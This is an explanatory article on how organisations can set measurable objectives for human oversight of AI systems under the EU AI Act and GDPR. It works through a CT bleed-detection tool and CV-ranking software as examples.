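# Setting Objectives for Human Oversight of AI Systems

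## What an oversight objective is and why it is set before deployment

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system while it is in use and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers, banks and public authorities now use systems whose mistakes can injure people or deprive them of a job, a loan or a benefit, so many laws require a person to oversee these systems. Those laws seldom specify what the person has to achieve. An *oversight objective* states which risk the person is to reduce, by what action and to what level. The people responsible for the system set this objective before they put the system to use. "A doctor stays in charge" is too vague to be an oversight objective. "A radiologist reads every scan that the software passed as clear" is closer because it specifies an action, but it still doesn't state how far the risk must be reduced.

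Much of the vocabulary comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in force since August 2024. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition, defines a *provider* as the party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a company sells scan-reading software to a hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A *high-risk AI system*, such as one used for hiring or credit scoring, belongs to a class that the Act permits but subjects to its strictest duties, including human oversight.

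The *overseer* is the person whose job is to monitor the system and intervene by overriding an output, stopping the system or passing the case to someone else. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseer is usually either a subject expert, who can judge whether an output is right, or someone trained in how AI systems fail.

With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. Both terms, as *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) describes them, specify when a person gets involved but not what the person is there to prevent. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than it deserves. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

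### A definition that turns on harm

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work out what human oversight of AI is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026), which presents the resulting framework, defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate "sufficiently" the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

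"Deliberate" means that catching an error by chance doesn't count as oversight. A nurse who happens to spot a wrong result has done something useful, but it is oversight in this sense only if somebody gave the nurse the role of checking results.

The criterion of harm is more demanding than it looks. A hospital can't meet it by showing that a radiologist opened every scan, because the comparison is with the harm that would have occurred without the radiologist. The comparison can also come out negative, since an overseer who overrules correct outputs adds errors of their own. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways for oversight to be effective, in rising order of difficulty:

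- Handover: people take over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence.
- Error detection: people spot inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them.
- Synergy: people correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone.

This definition depends heavily on the word "sufficiently" but does not set a level for it, and could not. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a working group of lawyers at the seminar concluded that any threshold for sufficient oversight needs a normative judgment. Somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable and for whom.

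### One scanning tool, three objectives

Gaube and colleagues work through the case of a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. It highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist can accept or ignore all of this and signs the report. The risks on their list include missed findings, unnecessary interventions and technical failures. They describe staff, information and interventions for the case as a whole and put no figures on success. Dividing the same material by objective gives roughly this:

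| | Catch missed bleeds | Avoid needless treatment | Take over when the tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Radiologists with time to read scans that the tool did not flag | Radiologists who check flagged scans before a stroke or surgical team acts | A clinical lead with authority to suspend the tool, IT staff, and enough radiologists to work without it |
| Information | Full images, symptoms, earlier scans, the tool's known blind spots | The highlighted region, the probability score, earlier scans, anatomy that resembles blood | Processing times, alert rates, scans that never reached the server |
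| Intervention | Correct the report and alert the neurosurgeons | Override the flag and hold back the escalation | Suspend the tool, return to unaided reading, inform the vendor |
| Evidence of success | Share of the tool's missed bleeds that radiologists find in time | Share of false flags that radiologists stop before treatment | Time from failure to safe unaided reading |

Bleeds that the tool misses are hard to catch because nothing prompts the overseer to look for them. The scan sits low on the worklist and looks routine, and the missing flag can itself reassure a radiologist who is short of time. The tool's highlighting is unlikely to help because the tool did not detect the bleed. Protected reading time helps, as does knowing that the tool tends to underperform on blurred images, patients who have recently had surgery, unusual presentations, and images from scanners unlike those in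 its training data.

When the objective is to prevent needless treatment, the alert already shows the radiologist where to look. The radiologist has to recognise quickly when it is false, for instance by spotting a calcification that the tool mistook for blood. If false alerts are frequent, it may be better to intervene above the level of the single scan, by having senior radiologists review overrides over weeks or months and restrict the tool to the patients for whom it works.

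A single radiologist could pursue both of these aims, but they compete for time and favor opposite decisions in doubtful cases. A radiologist told to miss nothing will act on faint shadows, so some healthy patients will go through further scans and referrals. If told instead to spare patients unnecessary procedures, the radiologist will let doubtful shadows pass, and some of those will be bleeds. Mathematical models express this trade-off through hit rates and false alarm rates. A hospital that asks for "good oversight" without choosing a balance leaves that choice to the radiologist on shift.

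The first step in taking over from a failed tool is noticing the failure, which requires little skill at reading scans. A scan that never reached the server may look identical on the worklist to one the tool judged clear, so the person who notices will probably be watching a system log. Radiologists then take over the reading, and they need to have kept up their skills. Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise that overseeing it requires.

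Suppose a hospital decides that missed bleeds matter most. Its objective might read: "The duty radiologist reads every unflagged emergency head CT within an hour and corrects the report where needed, so that at least nine in ten of the bleeds the tool misses are found before the patient leaves the department." The numbers are invented, but the objective contains a risk, an action and a level. The goal Gaube and colleagues give for radiologists in this case is to "identify inaccurate, misleading, or incomplete AI outputs at the patient case level", which contains an action and a broad class of risk but no level. They list how to set feasible oversight goals among the field's open questions.

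Whether an objective is feasible depends heavily on the setting. In the seminar's driving case, summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, one person remotely oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles without watching any of them continuously. The vehicles request help in critical situations but make time-critical decisions themselves. The overseer can change a route, call a task force or put a vehicle into a safe state, but can't brake in time, so "prevent collisions" would be an infeasible objective for this person.

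In another case from Gaube and colleagues, an AI system scores recorded job interviews, and poor transcription can lower the scores of applicants whose first language isn't English. A hiring manager who reviews one applicant at a time can check the transcript for errors but can't see that a whole group is scoring too low, because that requires comparing scores across groups. If an employer gives this manager the objective "prevent discrimination," the manager will be unable to meet much of it.

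### Why the objective comes first

The main argument for setting the objective in advance is that it guards against justification in hindsight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) argue in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that, because laws ask for effective oversight but concrete, testable standards for it are missing, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. The problem is worst when an audit relies on reasons that people supply afterwards, because anyone can then defend whatever they did as the best possible option.

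Suppose that after a year the hospital's radiologists have overridden the tool in 2% of cases. Management can present this as proof that the tool is accurate, just as it could have presented a rate of 15% as proof that the radiologists were vigilant. If a patient with a missed bleed dies, the hospital can reply that its radiologists were there to screen out false alarms, which they did. These defences are available because nobody wrote down beforehand what would count as failure. If the hospital had set the objective of finding nine in ten missed bleeds, it would have to report the share its radiologists found, and the override rate would be close to irrelevant.

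Langer, Lazar and Baum make this conceptual argument in a short position paper and don't document an audit that went wrong in this way. The logic seems sound without an example, but how often organisations exploit the gap is an empirical question. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that small businesses may hold back from using AI at all if they can't tell whether they comply.

In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, EU legislators acknowledged delays in preparing the technical standards for high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk now start to apply on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. Organisations that deploy systems before the standards are ready will have to set their own oversight objectives or operate without any.

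The objective should also be set before deployment for a practical reason, because some of the evidence needed to assess it is hard or impossible to recover later. To know what share of the bleeds the tool missed were caught by its radiologists, the hospital must link each of the tool's outputs to the patient's eventual diagnosis, which serves as the ground truth (the correct answer against which to score an output), and keep those records from the first day. It also needs an estimate of how many bleeds would go undetected without the radiologists' check. Staffing and software design depend on the objective too. Article 14 of the Act, which covers human oversight, has the provider identify oversight measures before the system reaches the market, and a provider could hardly choose them sensibly without knowing what they are for.

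One objection to setting an objective before deployment is that nobody knows enough at the start. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues hold that organisations can only reach effective oversight iteratively, by updating the design as new problems appear. That is probably right, but an organisation can still set an objective first and revise it later. It avoids the hindsight problem as long as it applies the revised objective only to new cases and continues to judge the cases it has already handled by the old one.

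People are valuable as overseers partly because they notice problems nobody anticipated, and a written objective can make them less likely to do so. A radiologist who looks only for missed bleeds, for example, might ignore an unfamiliar fault. This risk is a reason to give someone the broader job of looking for unexpected patterns. It is a weak reason for having no objective, because an overseer told to look out for everything has no basis for deciding what to check first.

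### Objectives and the measures that serve them

People often describe oversight by listing measures, such as a stop button, a training course, a warning about automation bias or a second signature. An organisation puts a measure in place in the hope of meeting an objective, but it can implement the measure fully without reducing harm. Meeting the objective does reduce harm, provided that the objective specifies a real reduction in risk.

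The European Commission's edition of *Article 14* gives a stop button as one way to interrupt a system. In the hospital, the button serves the aim of taking over from a failed tool, but only if somebody learns of the failure and has radiologists ready. It doesn't help a patient whose bleed the tool has just missed, because nobody yet knows there is anything to stop. What the button would achieve for the interview-scoring system is even less clear. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report that the seminar's hiring group counted the meaning of a "safe state" among its unsolved problems for systems that don't operate in real time. A half-finished round of applications has no obvious equivalent to a car pulling over.

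Training is a less obvious case because it could plausibly serve any of the hospital's aims, depending on what it covers. A course on the tool's blind spots helps with missed bleeds, a course on calcifications helps with false flags, and regular practice in unaided reading helps with breakdowns. An attendance list doesn't show which aim a course serves or whether anyone reads scans differently afterwards. The seminar group that worked on definitions likewise treated training, design and organisational conditions as things oversight needs to be effective, not as oversight itself.

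The distinction matters most when someone has to check compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum imagine a checklist with items such as whether the overseer has heard about over-reliance, has received adequate training and has a stop button. An auditor could check these items quickly, and the hospital could pass even if its radiologists were still missing most of the bleeds that the tool misses.

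## What the EU AI Act says oversight must achieve and what it leaves open

An auditor in the European Union would take most of the items for such a checklist from Article 14 of the AI Act. One of the article's five paragraphs states an aim for oversight. The others mostly cover the design of the system, the abilities of the overseer and, in one special case, the steps a deployer must follow.

An invented example helps show what each provision requires. A private haulage company buys software that ranks the CVs of people applying to drive its lorries. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses, so Article 14 covers it. The software vendor is the provider and the haulage company is the deployer. The overseer is a recruiter who reviews the rankings before the company invites anyone to interview.

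### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Because this is a design requirement, a provider can meet it before anyone uses the system. The article doesn't define "effectively".

Paragraph 2 states the only general outcome that oversight must aim for. In the European Commission's consolidated text, which includes the amendments of July 2026, oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The paragraph covers both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter treating an advisory ranking as a final decision. It particularly emphasises *residual risk*, the risk that remains despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so oversight is partly a backstop for those requirements. As Langer and colleagues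 list them, they range from data governance to accuracy and cybersecurity.

Paragraph 2 supplies only one of the three parts of an oversight objective, the risk, and describes it in three very broad classes. For the haulage company, those classes would include turning away qualified applicants because of their sex or origin, and shortlisting someone who is unfit to drive. The word "minimise" does not set a level, because paragraph 3 requires only measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The company therefore has to weigh how far to reduce the risks, whereas "minimise" taken literally would require it to keep adding recruiters until no further reduction was possible.

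The words "aim to" also leave room for argument, because a company whose recruiter missed every error could claim that the recruiter had been trying to find them. In their legal analysis *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) read "effectively" in paragraph 1 as making effectiveness the legal standard, so they would probably reject that defence. Their reading seems better, though it makes the missing definition of effectiveness matter more.

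Paragraph 3 also divides oversight measures into two types. The vendor builds the first type into the software where technically feasible, such as a screen that shows why a CV ranked low and a control that moves it back up. The vendor identifies the second type for the company to carry out, such as reading a weekly sample of rejected CVs. The vendor may use either type or both. It chooses before the sale, when it may know little about how many CVs the recruiter will have to read in a day.

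Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". All five are capabilities. For the recruiter, the evidence of having a capability differs from the evidence that applicants benefit from it:

| Capability in paragraph 4 | Evidence that the recruiter has it | Evidence that it protects applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits, monitor it and notice anomalies | The recruiter can describe which CVs the software reads badly | Share of wrongly rejected applicants whom the recruiter finds |
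| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter can explain what it is | Share of wrong rankings that the recruiter follows |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 70 is a rank and not a probability of success | Agreement between the recruiter's reading of the scores and an expert's reading of the same CVs |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | The override control works and the recruiter may use it | Share of overrides that turn out to be right |
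| Interrupt the system | The stop control works | Number of applicants affected before the recruiter stops a faulty run |

Read literally, the Act requires a vendor to have only the evidence in the middle column. A recruiter who understands the software and is free to reverse its rankings has all five capabilities, even if they never reverse one.

Paragraph 5, the most concrete part of the article, covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a person out of a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An auditor can check compliance by counting signatures, but the paragraph doesn't set a required level of accuracy for the two people. If each of them wrongly confirmed one false match in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both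 would confirm one in a hundred. If they were looking at the same misleading photograph, the joint rate could stay close to one in ten.

The two-person rule also has a wide exception. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can have some of the gravest consequences, such as arrest or deportation. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* partly addresses this gap. When police search recorded material for a person, it bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. It leaves open how good the additional human judgment has to be.

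### What the vendor and the company have to write down

Article 14 may not contain a complete objective, but in several places the Act's documentation duties come close to requiring someone to write one.

Responsibility starts with the vendor. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the vendor must run a risk management system throughout the software's life to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and adopt measures against them. It must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. These measures must reduce the residual risk until it "is judged to be acceptable".

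The vendor also compiles technical documentation to show that the software complies with the Act. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, these include the expected overall accuracy, accuracy for particular groups of people, and foreseeable sources of risk to safety and fundamental rights. The July 2026 amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows smaller companies to provide the same elements in a simplified form.

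The haulage company receives the instructions for use. *Article 13* requires these to include the software's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, circumstances that may create risks, the human oversight measures and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. The recruiter may learn that the software is 94% accurate and that someone should review low-ranked CVs. The required contents don't include how many wrong rankings the vendor expects that review to catch.

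Once the company starts using the software, Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must monitor the software in line with the instructions and suspend its use if it has reason to think that even correct use presents a risk as defined in the Act. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. As an employer, it must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Article 26 doesn't require a written oversight plan.

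Some deployers do have to write one, or something like it. *Article 27* requires them to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain systems. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services and, as *Recital 96* explains, some others such as banks and insurers. A city transport authority that bought software to recruit bus drivers would have to do the assessment, while a private haulage company using the same software to hire its own drivers would normally be exempt.

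The transport authority would have to describe the specific risks of harm to the people affected, how it will implement the oversight measures and what it will do if the risks materialise. It would then notify the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, of the results. This is the closest the Act comes to an oversight objective written by a deployer. The assessment covers risks and actions, and it gives a regulator a record from before the first use, which makes justification in hindsight harder. But it doesn't specify how well the oversight must work. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office remains responsible for a questionnaire to help deployers complete the assessment. If the questionnaire asked what share of errors the overseers should catch, many deployers would probably give a figure even though Article 27 doesn't require one.

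Article 72 requires the vendor to monitor the system after the sale and to include a post-market monitoring plan in its technical documentation. Article 9 requires it to evaluate further risks using the data it gathers. The vendor could use this monitoring to track how often recruiters reverse the system's rankings and how often they are right to do so. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start to apply to hiring systems.

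### Whether the pre-market test reaches the overseer

Article 9 also contains the kind of requirement that oversight objectives need. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, the provider must test it "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider therefore has to decide what to measure and what counts as good enough before it sees the results. Requiring the tests to cover the recruiter as well as the software would solve much of the problem.

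Most of the wording suggests that it doesn't. The tests apply to the AI system, and the metrics have to suit the system's intended purpose. Article 9 deals only with risks that development, design or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce, so it doesn't cover the risk that a recruiter has too many CVs to read. The test also takes place before the sale, when the vendor can't yet know who the recruiter will be.

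There is also a reasonable argument that the Act requires vendors to test oversight with people. Article 9 says testing must ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14. A vendor can hardly show that people can oversee its software effectively if it has never watched anyone try. Article 9 also requires the vendor to consider the likely context of use and the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and it allows testing in real-world conditions.

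The Act is probably best read as requiring the vendor to test whether people can oversee its software. The vendor might give thirty recruiters a batch of ranked CVs with known errors in the rankings, have them work at a realistic pace, and require in advance that they find at least 70% of the errors. But this duty is inferred from two separate provisions, and a vendor could try to satisfy it by checking that people can find the override button. On either reading, nobody has to test the haulage company's own recruiter.

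### What the haulage company has to decide for itself

Suppose the vendor's tests show that the software wrongly rejects 6 in every 100 qualified applicants. Article 9 doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable, what scale to use or who decides, although in practice the vendor has to decide first. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on the recruiter. If the recruiter finds half of the wrongly rejected applicants, 3 in every 100 qualified applicants still lose their chance, and if the recruiter finds only a tenth, more than 5 do. A vendor that accepts the residual risk because a person will review the rankings is therefore assuming that the reviewer will catch some share of the errors. That share is effectively an oversight objective, and if the vendor put it in the instructions, the hiring company could plan its staffing to meet it.

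The company then has to work out whether its oversight is effective. After a year, its records show that the recruiter moved forty low-ranked applicants back onto the shortlist. Like the hospital's override rate, that number means little without a ground truth. The company might learn how well the people it hired can drive, but it will rarely learn this about the people it rejected. If it keeps logs for only six months, it may also lose them before it can judge a new driver's record.

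Fairness measures raise a further difficulty because an overseer may disagree with their results. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from other researchers, in which a vendor treats its software as fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate of 0.30 is 75% of the men's rate of 0.40, so the result fails the vendor's test. An overseer may still judge the selection fair, and with groups this small that could be sensible, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

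Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer isn't bound by the vendor's 80% figure. The overseer has to protect applicants' rights under EU non-discrimination law, which has so far relied more on context than on statistics. The vendor, the employer and a court could therefore disagree about which rankings were wrong, and so about how many wrong rankings the recruiter caught.

Safety and fundamental rights can also conflict. Suppose the software marks down applicants who haven't driven for several years, and the vendor's data show that such drivers have slightly more accidents in their first months, but the rule also excludes many women returning from parental leave. A recruiter who restores these applicants reduces the risk of discrimination and may increase the risk of accidents. Article 14 lists health, safety and fundamental rights without ranking them. The "appropriate balance" that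 Article 9 calls for is between measures for meeting the Act's various requirements, not between these interests.

Legislators couldn't easily have solved this with a formula. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the Act joins two legal traditions that treat risk differently. Product safety law assumes that people can measure harm and compare it with a baseline of acceptable risk. Fundamental rights law requires any interference with a person's rights to be proportionate, and aims for the greatest possible protection. An expected number of accidents and an infringement of equal treatment can't be measured in the same unit. The company could still state in advance how its recruiter should handle returning drivers, for example by inviting them to a supervised driving test, and get legal advice on whether that complies with non-discrimination law.

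Finally, the company must settle its share of the work. The vendor's instructions recommend that a trained recruiter review low-ranked CVs. Article 26 leaves the company free to organise its own resources when it implements such measures, so the company gives one recruiter 400 CVs a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that allows 72 seconds for each. The vendor can say that it identified a suitable measure, and the company can say that it carried the measure out. A regulator might object that the recruiter lacked the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, which is probably the strongest legal objection. But nothing in Articles 14 and 26 makes either party responsible for the share of wrong rankings that the recruiter finds.

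A company that puts its own name or trade mark on another provider's high-risk system becomes a provider itself, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes. If the haulage company rebranded the software, it would have to both identify the oversight measures and carry them out.

### The automation bias clause

The requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias shows that the difference between a capability and an outcome can matter a great deal. To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias mentioned in the Act, although people can also err in the opposite direction through *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm has proved more accurate.

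The legislative history does little to clarify what the clause should achieve. The European Commission included it in its first draft in April 2021. The European Parliament had warned in an opinion that people might trust AI more than their own judgment, referring to experiments. The final Act omits that explanation, even from Recital 73, the explanatory passage on human oversight.

Read narrowly, the clause requires the vendor to tell recruiters that automation bias exists, and a paragraph in the manual might be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read it this way. They argue for a broader reading, under which the measures must make over-reliance less likely. They reason that awareness matters only because it is supposed to reduce bias, and that a duty to enable effective oversight would be meaningless if nobody checked whether the measures worked.

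This is persuasive as an account of the clause's purpose, but it fits the wording less well. The clause refers to awareness, and only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a vendor facing a substantial fine could reasonably insist on the literal meaning. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves point out that some measures, such as a lighter workload, can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

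Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, personality, training, accountability for results, interface design, workload, task complexity and the social environment. The haulage company's vendor controls the interface and the instructions, and the company controls most of the rest, yet Article 14 places the duty to address automation bias on the vendor. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that "competence, training and authority" includes protection against automation bias wherever the deployer controls its causes. They present this as a plausible interpretation, and a court might not adopt it.

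The Omnibus has since made the general rules on staff knowledge less demanding. Providers and deployers must support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but they don't have to guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. Article 26 still separately requires overseers to have the necessary competence, so ensuring their competence now depends more on that requirement.

Because the Act mentions only over-reliance on AI, it may also encourage under-reliance. A vendor worried about the clause could design its screens to make recruiters suspicious of every ranking. Recruiters would then overturn some correct rankings, which would harm the company and the applicants who lost their places. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the focus on automation bias may reflect a preference for human autonomy, in which a person's own mistake is less objectionable than one copied from a machine.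 If so, legislators chose which error they dislike more but did not indicate how many errors of the other kind they would accept to avoid it.

Proving a breach would be difficult under either reading. One bad decision rarely shows that the recruiter was biased, because they might have made the same mistake without the software. An experiment that re-created the working conditions could settle the matter but would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will have to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including what the recruiter was told and the time stamps on each decision. If the recruiter approved a ranking every five seconds, an expert would have good reason to suspect inattention but couldn't tell from the time stamps whether the rankings were wrong.

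Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. The most rigorous approach they consider is to test each oversight arrangement for this bias, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost on every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they offer a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists, though this would be open to the same objection as any checklist of measures.

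### When Article 14 applies

A company can't avoid these duties by putting a person in charge. On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it can't change the provider's intended purpose or area of use for the system. A summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, adds that human oversight is a condition of compliance. The haulage company therefore can't argue that its software is low-risk because a recruiter makes the final choice.

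Human involvement can still matter indirectly. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in otherwise high-risk areas if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task or improve the result of work a person has already completed. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that human involvement may be part of assessing whether a system qualifies. The provider makes this assessment itself, documents the result and, under the Omnibus, must still register the system in an EU database.

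Laux and Ruschemeier regard this exemption as a gap in protection. It relies on people exercising independent judgment, but automation bias can lead them to follow a system that its provider intended only to support their judgment. If the provider classifies the system as exempt, the requirements of Article 14, including the clause on automation bias, don't apply.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* gives 23 June 2026 as the end of the consultation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to later guidelines. Anyone relying on the May text should check whether the Commission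 has since adopted a final version or issued those later guidelines. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Legislators originally set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date.

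Even then, two further provisions could keep Article 14 from applying fully. The first is a grace period, which the Omnibus clarifies. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the cut-off date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The haulage company could therefore buy ranking software in 2028 that was designed without considering Article 14.

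The other provision lets the European Commission limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, among others, to regulated products where product safety law already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission must specify the details by 2 August 2027. This could affect the brain-scan tool discussed earlier, since medical device laws are among those that qualify. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 under this provision, so the hospital would still have to assign competent overseers even if a medical device rule replaced part of Article 14.

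### Whether to leave the standard open

The best reason for leaving the standard open is that Article 14 covers systems as varied as exam scoring, credit decisions and robot-assisted surgery. A catch rate that made sense for surgery would not be useful for exam scoring, and the harm from a missed error differs enormously between the two. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue that a fixed list of measures against automation bias for all uses could miss what matters in a particular workplace. The research is also unsettled, and a technical standard is easier to revise than a regulation.

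That argument depends on the standards being published and addressing the right question. They are already late, and the recitals of the Omnibus acknowledge that without timely guidance, interpretation and application may differ across member states. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that standards will resolve all the difficult normative questions. Engineers can specify how to count wrongly rejected applicants, but they have no special authority to decide how many are tolerable. Until somebody else decides, that choice is left to vendors and employers, who benefit from cheap oversight and don't bear most of the harm.

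The variety among systems is a good argument against setting a single figure for all of them, but a much weaker one against requiring each organisation to write down its own. Article 9 already does this for the software. The vendor chooses the metrics and thresholds but must define them before testing. Legislators could have extended the same rule to overseers by requiring either the vendor to state an expected catch rate in the instructions or the haulage company to set one before first use.

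Such a rule would give small companies more to document, and some would choose targets so low that their recruiters would almost certainly meet them. But if a company states that it expects its recruiter to find one in ten of the wrongly rejected applicants, a regulator can ask, before the company has rejected anyone, why the figure isn't higher.

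## What other laws require of the human in an automated decision

Besides the AI Act, the haulage company must follow data protection law, because it processes personal data about applicants. The first issue under that law is whether the recruiter takes part in the decision at all. Canada and the United States have rules for their own public authorities, and those rules start from how much harm a decision could do. To compare these rules, we can ask whether each one states a purpose for the human role, what the person must be able to do, whether there is a threshold for doing it well enough, and who has to show evidence.

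### Laws under which a human reviewer lightens the duties

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan or a job. A company may fully automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the result, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

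A human can therefore step in before the decision, which takes it outside Article 22, or afterwards, when somebody complains. A reviewer can see every case beforehand, but afterwards sees only those that people contest. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 100 applicants and 10 of them ask for a review. Even a flawless reviewer can help only those 10. Hardly anyone will contest a loan that the bank should have refused, so wrongful approvals stay in place.

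Article 22 doesn't specify what the human is there to prevent. Recital 71, which explains the article, says companies should minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects through technical and organisational measures, but it doesn't assign any specific part of this to the human reviewer.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement in a decision must be meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's output without actually influencing the result, the decision is still automated. The company should record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

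Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, help to explain why this test is necessary. They observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, and argue that Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires a form of human on the loop. They define these terms causally, so a recruiter whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop, however routine the sign-off is. The regulators' test excludes rubber-stamping, which would pass if causal position were the only requirement.

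The recruiter with 72 seconds for each CV has the authority to change a ranking, but probably no one could consider all the relevant data in that time. With more time, the recruiter would probably pass the test. A recruiter who reads every CV attentively but has poor judgment would probably pass too, even if the changes make the shortlist worse. The test only establishes that a person influenced the decision, so an oversight objective would also have to cover whether that influence reduced harm.

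In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court rejected this argument because it would leave a gap in protection. The applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

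The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice set no percentage for "strongly". A judge would probably find strong reliance if a bank refused 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but it is hard to say at 60. A high refusal rate could also mean that the score is accurate and staff reach the same view independently. The bank could test this by having staff assess some applications without seeing the score, although the ruling doesn't require it.

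In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described the plan as a move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft from the member states' side dated 20 February, appears to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). This legislation is separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act in July 2026. As of spring 2026, the original Article 22 still applied, but the negotiators could return to the restructuring, so anyone relying on the wording will need to check the outcome.

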